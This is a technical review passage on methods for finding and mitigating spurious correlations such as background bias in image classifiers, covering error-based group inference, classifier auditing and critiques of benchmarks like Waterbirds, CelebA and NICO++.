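KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows the more they differ. The five-photograph split has a size penalty of 1.35, and the cows-against-camels split has a label penalty of 1.39. A split into 750 and 250 photographs, each half cows and half camels, has neither penalty.

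The target of 25% also limits how closely the split can match the true groups. Only 50 photographs have unusual backgrounds, so the best test part of 250 contains all 50 plus 200 ordinary ones. The background rule would then score 100% on the training part and 80% on the test part. The Splitter can choose a smaller test part, but it is penalised for doing so.

On Waterbirds, the Splitter made the link between landbirds and land stronger in the training part and weaker in the test part. Bao and Barzilay show this in a plot of group proportions, but do not report precision or recall for the minority groups. They also pooled the skewed training set with the balanced validation set, which raises the minority share from 5% to 14% (839 of 5,994 images). If a test part with a quarter of the images contained every minority image, it would still be only 56% minority. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI,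 accuracy fell from 79.4% on a random split to 27.8% on the learned one. Sentences with negation words mostly had the label "contradiction" in the training part and other labels in the test part. This link between negation and contradiction was already a known bias in the dataset.

Indirect evidence of the match comes from using the two parts of each class as groups for group DRO. These are worst-group accuracies from Bao and Barzilay's comparison, some of which they took from earlier papers:

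| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 64.8% | 41.1% |
| Just Train Twice | None | 62.5% | 40.6% |
| Group DRO with learned splits | None | 86.1% | 83.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO with predicted attributes | Validation | 88.2% | 88.9% |
| Group DRO with true groups | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |

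The learned splits provide most of the benefit of true groups. The CelebA result is more convincing because the dataset's validation images are as skewed as its training images. To select a model, Bao and Barzilay applied the Splitter to the validation set and used the worst accuracy across the resulting groups.

Like Spread Spurious Attribute, the simple "predicted attributes" baseline uses a classifier trained on the labelled validation images to guess the groups of the training images. This classifier recognised Waterbirds backgrounds with 94.8% accuracy. The baseline beat Just Train Twice with the same labels, so a developer who has validation labels gains little by inferring the groups from a model's errors.

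### Unstable rules and cross-mistakes

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues introduced in 2021, starts from a fixed classifier trained in the standard way. It then divides the training images into two environments, chosen to make the classifier's rule as unstable as possible between them. If the rule is "grass means cow", one environment would hold the images where the rule is right and the other those where it is wrong. A second method then learns a classifier that works in both environments.

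EIIL assumes that the fixed classifier relies mainly on the spurious attribute. If the classifier also recognises the animals, or has memorised the exceptions, it is about equally reliable on all the images, and EIIL separates the groups less clearly. In Bao and Barzilay's comparison, EIIL reached 78.7% on Waterbirds with group labels for validation and 64.5% without them, about the same as standard training. Garg and colleagues list 87.3% for EIIL with validation labels, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

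Pezeshki and colleagues (2023) addressed memorisation with cross-risk minimisation (XRM). They trained two networks on different random halves of the training data and used each network's confident mistakes on the other half to divide the images into groups. In the cow and camel photographs, a network can memorise the 15 or so unusual images in its own half, but it was not trained on the 15 in the other half and may still get most of them wrong. The method needs no group labels for validation. It assumes that both halves contain the bias, that both networks learn it, and that confident mistakes reflect it. Mislabelled images undermine the last assumption because they also produce confident "mistakes" when they are in the other half.

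### Shared features and persistent groups

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, use errors to find a shortcut inside the network instead of a group of images. If the network answers "camel" for both a camel on sand and a cow on sand, the features that the two images share are a plausible shortcut. The method learns a small number of directions in the network's feature space that are enough on their own to produce the shared answer. It then refits the last layer so that the loss is low on real images and high on the shortcut features alone:

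minimise λ × (loss on images) / (loss on shortcut features)

Here λ is a setting that balances the two. The researchers used half of the validation set to find shortcuts and refit the layer, and the other half to choose settings by worst-class accuracy. They compared the method with last-layer retraining on balanced classes, using the same half:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|
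| Standard training | 80.3% | 45.6% | 22.0% |
| Last-layer retraining, balanced classes | 90.3% | 72.2% | 72.7% |
| ShortcutProbe | 90.8% | 83.4% | 75.0% |

The half-point lead on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs, but the results on CelebA are better evidence that finding the shortcut helps. On CheXpert, however, the method still worked to some extent when random directions replaced the learned ones, so part of its benefit comes from something other than correctly identifying the bias. When Zheng and colleagues searched for shortcuts in the Waterbirds training set instead of held-out images, accuracy barely improved, because the network made too few mistakes on images it had already seen.

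Garg and colleagues keep the inferred groups in the final classifier. Their method, neural classification trees, first trains a network on the ordinary labels, then splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. It then trains the network to predict both the class and the branch, and can repeat the split. At test time, the predicted branch is a guess at the image's group.

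On Waterbirds, the hard branches captured 82.2% of landbirds on water and 74.4% of waterbirds on land. The easy branches kept 92.3% of landbirds on land and 89.5% of waterbirds on water. These high rates don't make the hard branches pure. If the same rates applied to the training set, the hard landbird branch would hold about 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 on land.

Without group labels in training or validation, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 ± 0.9% on Waterbirds and 86.1 ± 0.9% on CelebA. It made little difference on two datasets where standard training already did well. On skin lesions, where coloured patches mostly accompany benign cases, the AUC was 95.9%, compared with 95.7% for standard training, and the hard benign branch captured only 47.3% of benign lesions without a patch. On handwritten digits with a rare "8", worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with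 93.9% for standard training. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the division fails when minority images are easy to learn, because the first network then classifies them correctly.

### Auditing a finished classifier

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* presents a method for developers who receive a finished model and cannot retrain it. The method needs a held-out audit set with class labels but no group labels. It breaks the network's internal response to small image patches into a few concepts, such as "open water" or "feathers". For every misclassified image, it then calculates the small change in the internal response that would make the right answer more likely, and checks which concepts this change adds or removes.

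Suppose the network misses a waterbird on land. The bird is there, so the quickest correction is often to add water. If the network wrongly labels a landbird on water "waterbird", the correction removes water. The bias score of a concept for one class is

½ × (net share of missed images where the correction adds the concept + net share of false alarms where it removes the concept)

Concepts that score above 0.55 count as likely biases. The study then suppresses them while the network runs, without changing its parameters.

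It tested three kinds of audit set on coloured digits, where colour matched the label in 95% of training images. The biased audit set kept this link, the unbiased one made all combinations equally common, and the shifted one paired digits with different colours. High scores pointed to colour with all three, but less reliably with the biased set, which contains fewer informative errors. Finding the bias did not translate into better predictions, however:

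| Audit set | Concepts flagged | Worst-group accuracy after suppression |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | – | 31.2% |
| Biased | 4.9 | 23.0% |
| Unbiased | 5.7 | 15.0% |
| Shifted | 2.7 | 30.4% |

Suppressing the same number of random concepts did more damage in every case. The study suggests that colour and shape share the same concepts here, so removing one also removes some of the other.

The method did better on more natural images. Suppression raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The study describes both audit sets as biased, but the images came from the validation splits, and the standard Waterbirds validation split is balanced. If the Waterbirds audit set came from that standard split, it contained far more informative errors than a developer would find in ordinary held-out data.

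The study also audited a network trained on digits without a colour bias. No concept scored above 0.7, which the study takes as a sign that the method does not invent biases. But at the threshold of 0.55, the method flagged an average of 1.4 concepts with the biased audit set and 2.1 with the unbiased one. Suppressing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% and 75.5% respectively. A developer who doesn't know whether a model is biased could therefore make a good model worse by applying the method.

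A dataset can also have several shortcuts, and dividing images only into right and wrong predictions mixes them together. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) separates them by location in the image. It compares maps of the regions that influence three networks: the one under audit, one trained to predict the spurious attribute, and one trained on data balanced by that attribute. A region counts as shortcut evidence if the maps for the audited and attribute networks both mark it as important beyond what the balanced network explains. Clustering these maps over many images gives recurring patterns.

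Across five datasets, including Waterbirds, the patterns differed in their error rates and mix of groups, and an auditor could use them to find images with high error rates. The method needs labels for a known attribute, so it can help find where and how a suspected bias acts, but it can't replace the label-free methods when nobody knows which attribute to suspect.

### When errors do not mark the bias

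The main objection to inferring groups from errors is that a classifier can be wrong for many reasons. The inference works only if errors are concentrated in the minority groups, errors elsewhere do little harm, and the data contain images from those groups.

Minority groups are usually overrepresented among the errors, though often only slightly. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on MultiNLI, the worst group made up 1.0% of the training examples and 2.2% of the error set, and a third of the group was missing from the error set. On CelebA, blond men made up 0.9% of the training images and 9.4% of the errors. Minority examples were not the majority of errors in either dataset, but Just Train Twice only needs their share of the error set to be higher than their share of the training set.

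The other errors can even be useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the Waterbirds error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, probably because repeating these images had compensated for the shortage of waterbirds. When they instead replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, accuracy hardly changed, at 86%. This is good evidence that, at least on Waterbirds, the benefit comes from the mix of groups in the error set and not from the particular images that the first network misclassified.

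Wrong labels are more harmful. Suppose 30 of the 570 photographs on usual backgrounds have the wrong label. The background rule's predictions disagree with the labels of these 30 as well as those of the 30 real exceptions, so half of the error set is labelling mistakes, and the second network trains on each of them 19 times. Waterbirds has few such mistakes if its species labels are right, but a large collection labelled in a hurry may contain more mislabelled images than minority images.

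Bao and Barzilay argue that irrelevant errors affect their method less because it measures the gap in performance between two parts of the data, and a weak Predictor does badly on both. This answers the concern about weak networks, but the Splitter could still create a gap by moving all the blurred or mislabelled photographs to the test part. When Bao and Barzilay gave random wrong labels to 10% or 20% of a set of handwritten digits, the Splitter put more than 99% of the mislabelled digits in the test part. That makes it a good detector of wrong labels, but they warn that training a network to do well on the worst part would then force it to memorise the mistakes, so someone has to look at the images before using the split.

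These methods cannot find errors caused by the background when the correlation strength is 100%. If every polar bear in a dataset is on snow and every Samoyed dog is on grass, a classifier that uses only the background makes no errors. Any errors a network does make must have another cause, so upweighting them would not correct the bias. An audit set from another source can help, and *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* recommends targeted stress tests or shifted data when errors are scarce. Photographs from a new place may happen to show the animals on other backgrounds, but a developer who deliberately collects polar bears on grass must already have guessed the bias.

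## Whether the benchmarks measure reliance on background

A debiasing method that does well on Waterbirds may not help with other background biases. Any of three assumptions could be wrong: that the method raised worst-group accuracy, that higher worst-group accuracy means the classifier relies less on the background, and that a method that reduces this reliance on Waterbirds will also do so for other objects and scenes.

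### Label errors and pretraining

A higher worst-group accuracy should mean that the classifier recognises more of the birds, but only if the labels are right. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found two faults in Waterbirds. Some landbirds were labelled "waterbird" because their species names resemble those of waterbirds. Some background scenes already contained birds before another was pasted in, so an image labelled "landbird" could also show a waterbird.

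After the researchers corrected the labels and removed the images with extra birds, standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.8 ± 1.3%, which they compare with the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. This comparison isn't controlled, since other laboratories have reported 65% to 80% for standard training without mentioning any corrections. On the corrected images, group DRO scored 89.3 ± 3.1%, about 8 points above standard training. The best group DRO score in Sagawa and colleagues' results was 31 points above standard training.

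A single mislabelled species can distort worst-group accuracy. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) lists the eastern towhee, a bird of woodland and scrub, under "water". The Waterbirds labels may contain the same mistake. If they do, the test set has about 29 towhees, about 14 of them on land, since CUB has roughly 59 photographs per species. Those 14 would be about 2% of the 642 test images labelled as waterbirds on land. A classifier that ignored the background and correctly called every towhee a landbird would therefore lose about two points of worst-group accuracy.

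Pretraining can also distort the comparison. Yu and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet's labels already contain information about the test images, mostly when those images resemble ImageNet's. They consider training from scratch the safest test, but few developers work that way, and many of the usual datasets are too small for it. Their experiments did not include Waterbirds, but the concern probably applies there too, because its birds come from ordinary photographs and ImageNet has many bird photographs. Pretraining could favour methods that leave the pretrained features largely unchanged.

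### A better score from a classifier that uses the shortcut

A classifier can become more accurate on the minority groups even if it still uses the spurious attribute. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) gives a medical example. Its classifiers detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. In the training data, 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain, compared with 25% of the others.

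Kina and Petersen treat the shortcut as a problem of calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match real frequencies. If the two classes are equally common, a collapsed lung occurs in 75% of the training patients with a drain and 25% of those without. An X-ray in which the lung itself gives no clue then gets a probability of 0.75 with a drain and 0.25 without. To correct this, they convert each probability r from its group's prevalence π to a common prevalence π*:

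corrected r = (π*/π) · r / [(π*/π) · r + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π)) · (1 − r)]

With π* = 0.5, both probabilities in the example become 0.5. In the experiments, the researchers refitted each group's probabilities on that group's validation images, weighted so that the two classes counted equally. They did not change the network.

The table gives the AUC for X-rays in which the drain matches the diagnosis and for those in which it contradicts the diagnosis. DenseNet is an ordinary image network, and MedSigLIP is a pretrained medical model whose features the researchers kept fixed.

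| Network and method | Drain matches | Drain contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, standard training | 99.5% | 22.6% |
| DenseNet, last-layer retraining | 80.6% | 45.2% |
| DenseNet, recalibrated | 73% | 73% |
| MedSigLIP, standard training | 89.3% | 56.8% |
| MedSigLIP, recalibrated | 75.7% | 87.4% |

Recalibration gave DenseNet its most even result, but this isn't evidence that the classifier ignores the drain, because the method corrects each prediction using knowledge of whether the test image shows one. Recalibrated MedSigLIP does better when the drain contradicts the diagnosis than when it matches, which suggests that the method overcorrects.

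In their review of earlier work, Kina and Petersen conclude that mitigation has had only partial success. Methods often give up overall performance for a modest reduction in shortcut use, and their effect varies between datasets and shortcuts. Their own best DenseNet result is also a partial success, since an AUC of 73% is far from reliable diagnosis. That AUC is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 points, because each test set has 100 images, 25 for each combination of diagnosis and drain.

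### Trading one shortcut for another

A classifier can also stop using the background and start using something else. To test this, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars in 2023, a dataset with two spurious attributes, the scene and a second object. They found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another.

To see why, suppose a developer has labels only for the scene and balances the scenes within each class. The second object still matches the car in 95% of the images, so a network can keep its training loss low by relying on that object more. Here are invented accuracies for such a case:

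| Test images | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scene is unusual | 85% | 95% |
| Only the second object is unusual | 88% | 75% |

A benchmark that varied only the scene would show the ten-point gain but not the thirteen-point loss. Waterbirds has labels for only one spurious attribute, so it can't show this kind of trade-off.

Using two attributes also makes the smallest groups much smaller. If the scene and the second object vary independently within a class, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the class's images have both an unusual scene and an unusual second object, or ten images in a class of 4,000.

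The SpuCo datasets of Joshi and colleagues make the task harder by adding classes and backgrounds. In SpuCoSun, each class appears on four kinds of background. A method that splits every class into "right" and "wrong" predictions can match the two groups per class in Waterbirds, but not the four in SpuCoSun. Under standard training, average and worst-group accuracy differ by 67 points, so a debiasing method could help a great deal. However, Joshi and colleagues found standard training surprisingly robust after enough tuning, so the size of the gap partly depends on how much the researchers tuned the baseline.

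### Three requirements for a benchmark

The last step of the reasoning is that success on one benchmark predicts success elsewhere. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) first checked this in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, using published results from SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues' software library for comparing training methods. Across methods, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only mildly correlated with worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and negatively correlated with worst-group accuracy on NICO++. Last-layer retraining was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

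Averaging over benchmarks that disagree makes little sense if some of them measure something else. Bell and colleagues therefore propose three requirements:

1. **Standard training must fail on some group.** They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
2. **Different methods must get different scores.** They measure this by the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across 22 methods.
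3. **Similar benchmarks must agree.** Two benchmarks on which the spurious correlation causes similar difficulty should rank the methods similarly.

To apply the third requirement, they needed to measure how much difficulty the spurious correlation causes. They argue that this difficulty depends on how often the attribute appears with the label, how easily the network can learn the attribute, and how easily it can learn the object.

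Mutual information, a common measure of the link between two variables, captures how strongly the background is correlated with the class, but not whether a network can use the background. For two equally common classes at a correlation strength of 95%, it is 0.495 whether the backgrounds are forests or pure noise, although a network can't use pure noise.

Their alternative, K, compares two networks on the group with the lowest accuracy. One has had standard training, and the other has had training in which each image's weight is inversely proportional to the size of its group:

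K = log [P(true labels of the worst test group | its images, reweighted network) / P(true labels of the worst test group | its images, standard network)]

Suppose the standard network gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.20 for an image of a waterbird on land, and the reweighted network gives it 0.75. K for that image is log(0.75 / 0.20) = 1.32. The formula refers to the whole group, but the reported values make sense only as averages per image, since a total of 1.32 over hundreds of images would be negligible. K is high when discouraging use of the attribute helps a lot and near zero when it makes no difference.

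Bell and colleagues tested K by altering datasets. K rose as they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, and when they added noise to the birds. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. Randomly changing some of the background labels made K less sensitive to the correlation. Computing K with group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (r = 0.97).

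### Which benchmarks met the requirements

For each pair of benchmarks, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' worst-group accuracies. They then fitted a line showing how a benchmark's agreement with the others falls as the difference in K grows. The table's last column gives the steepness of that fall, so higher is better. The two columns before it give standard deviations in percentage points.

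| Benchmark | K | Across groups | Across methods | Fall in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| Coloured digits | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MetaShift | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNet-9, original images | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
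| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues made two of these benchmarks as checks. Citybirds is Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes instead of water and land. Animals vs. Plants has photographs from Asia and Europe, with continent as the supposed spurious attribute. A simple classifier could not tell the continents apart better than chance, so the attribute should be useless as a shortcut.

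Animals vs. Plants is also a useful control for class imbalance. Reweighting the Waterbirds groups removes both the background bias and the shortage of waterbirds, so part of the K of 1.32 could come from the shortage alone. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds but no usable shortcut, and its K is only 0.22. Most of the difficulty in Waterbirds therefore seems to come from the backgrounds.

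Waterbirds, Citybirds and CelebA meet all three requirements, but Bell and colleagues say nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels, which annotators assigned by appearance, could reinforce harmful views. MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants meet the first two requirements but not the third. The original-image version of ImageNet-9 meets none of them.

Bell and colleagues' result does not show that ImageNet classifiers ignore the background. SubpopBench has no background labels for ImageNet-9, so the methods treat each class as a group. If the classes are similar in size, reweighting them changes little, and K will be close to zero however much the network relies on the background. Xiao and colleagues measured a background gap of 20.2 points using edited ImageNet-9 images. Bell and colleagues' result is a good reason not to compare debiasing methods by their accuracy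 on the original images, but it does not apply to the edited versions.

### How far the results support the ranking of methods

In Bell and colleagues' own table, the best method on Waterbirds is LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images and has a worst-group accuracy of 86.98%. A different method is best in their figure of published results. They used the same library and the same rules, with 16 random settings per method and three training runs of the best setting, and do not explain the difference. The leading methods may be so close that a new set of runs reorders them.

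Citybirds allows a more direct check, since it has the same birds, group sizes and K as Waterbirds. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Waterbirds | Citybirds |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | 86.98% | 88.52% |
| Reweighting the loss | 86.68% | 90.50% |
| Drawing groups equally often | 85.57% | 88.16% |
| Group DRO | 84.79% | 89.46% |

Group DRO is last of the four on Waterbirds and second on Citybirds. Changing only the scenery can reverse differences of one or two points, so the methods' order on Waterbirds is weak evidence of their order on other backgrounds. However, all four do well on both benchmarks, and some methods are also dependable on more varied data. Bell and colleagues found that group DRO, reweighting, resampling and retraining the classifier's last stage had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between benchmarks.

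Waterbirds and NICO++ may disagree because scores on NICO++ are noisy, not because the two benchmarks measure different things. Three methods scored 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% on NICO++. These are 15/45, 16/45 and 17/45, which is what a worst group of 15 test images would give over three training runs. If the worst group is that small, successive scores differ by one correct prediction across the three runs, and the standard error of each score is about 12 points. Bell and colleagues point out that scores vary about as much across methods on NICO++ as on Waterbirds, with standard deviations of 5.8 and 6.2 points. This shows that NICO++ doesn't give every method the same score, but the variation could still be noise.

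Their second requirement has the same weakness, because random variation also makes scores differ. It also has no stated cutoff. MetaShift passes with a standard deviation of 2.95 points, and ImageNet-9 fails with 2.16. The first requirement detects unevenness between groups whatever its cause, so Animals vs. Plants passes it despite having no usable shortcut.

The third requirement relies on lines fitted to a few benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds score highest on it, but one is a copy of the other, so some agreement between them is expected. The verdict on MultiNLI is even less certain. Bell and colleagues say that K depends on the type of network, so K values from text and image models should not be compared. Only one other benchmark in the analysis uses text, so the MultiNLI line apparently includes such comparisons.

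All three tests also need group labels, and none can detect a second shortcut that nobody has labelled.

### Choosing a method for a new dataset

Bell and colleagues suggest that developers calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that did best on it. They compared this with choosing the method with the highest average over all benchmarks (group DRO) or over only the valid ones (resampling, which draws from each group equally often). They report that choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of eight datasets.

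One of those five is a tie, and three of the four wins are by less than half a point. On MetaShift, the method from the closest benchmark scored 72.3%, compared with 80.0% for resampling. Averaged over the eight datasets, worst-group accuracy was 71.5% for group DRO, 72.3% for resampling and 71.8% for the method from the closest benchmark. Using only valid benchmarks helps a little, but matching K adds nothing on average in these results.

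K was low on Dollar Street, one of the eight datasets, which has photographs of household objects from different regions of the world. The three methods scored between 58.7% and 59.3%. Classifiers often do worse on objects from outside the West, but Bell and colleagues suggest that spurious correlation may not be the main cause of this gap. If so, a debiasing method that performs well on Waterbirds would not address the main cause.

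### When familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

Benchmarks made from natural photographs raise a related doubt. Miller and colleagues found that networks that are more accurate at familiar camera locations are usually more accurate at new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this pattern is a sign that a benchmark does not test harmful spurious correlations. If it did, relying more on the spurious correlation would raise a network's accuracy on familiar data and lower it on shifted data.

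The cows and camels show the difference. These three classifiers are invented:

| Classifier | Usual backgrounds | Unusual backgrounds | Original test set | Inverted test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak animal recogniser | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Good animal recogniser | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Good recogniser that also uses the ground | 99% | 60% | 97% | 62% |

Better recognition of animals raises both the original and inverted test scores by ten points. Using the ground as well raises the original score by seven more points but lowers the inverted score by 28. If networks fall on a rising line when one score is plotted against the other, they probably differ mainly in how well they recognise animals, or the test images don't make the ground misleading.

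Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a change in the data reveals reliance on spurious features, and find that most of the leading datasets they audited still show accuracy on the line. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* gives one of these conditions, which is that non-causal correlations must reverse or become much weaker outside the training data. An inverted test set meets this condition by construction, but a new camera location may not. To find natural data that meet it, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

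In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises a tendency to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use. Benchmarks with accuracy on the line encourage this assumption, because any network that does well on familiar data also scores well on them.

A rising line still doesn't prove that the networks ignore the background. If they all rely on it to about the same degree, they will lose similar amounts of accuracy on the shifted images and keep their order. The line can also come from pooling different kinds of test image. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found this by searching test sets for subsets where the pattern doesn't hold.

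For example, suppose 800 test photographs have backgrounds that still help and 200 have backgrounds that mislead. If a new network raises accuracy from 80% to 90% on the 800 but lowers it from 60% to 45% on the 200, overall accuracy rises from 76% to 81%. The benchmark score improves even though the network does worse on the images that test for background bias.

A benchmark can be a poor measure of reliance on background even if accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data aren't positively correlated. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the correlation negative. A developer who sees the two scores move in opposite directions should therefore check the training labels before concluding that the background is the cause.
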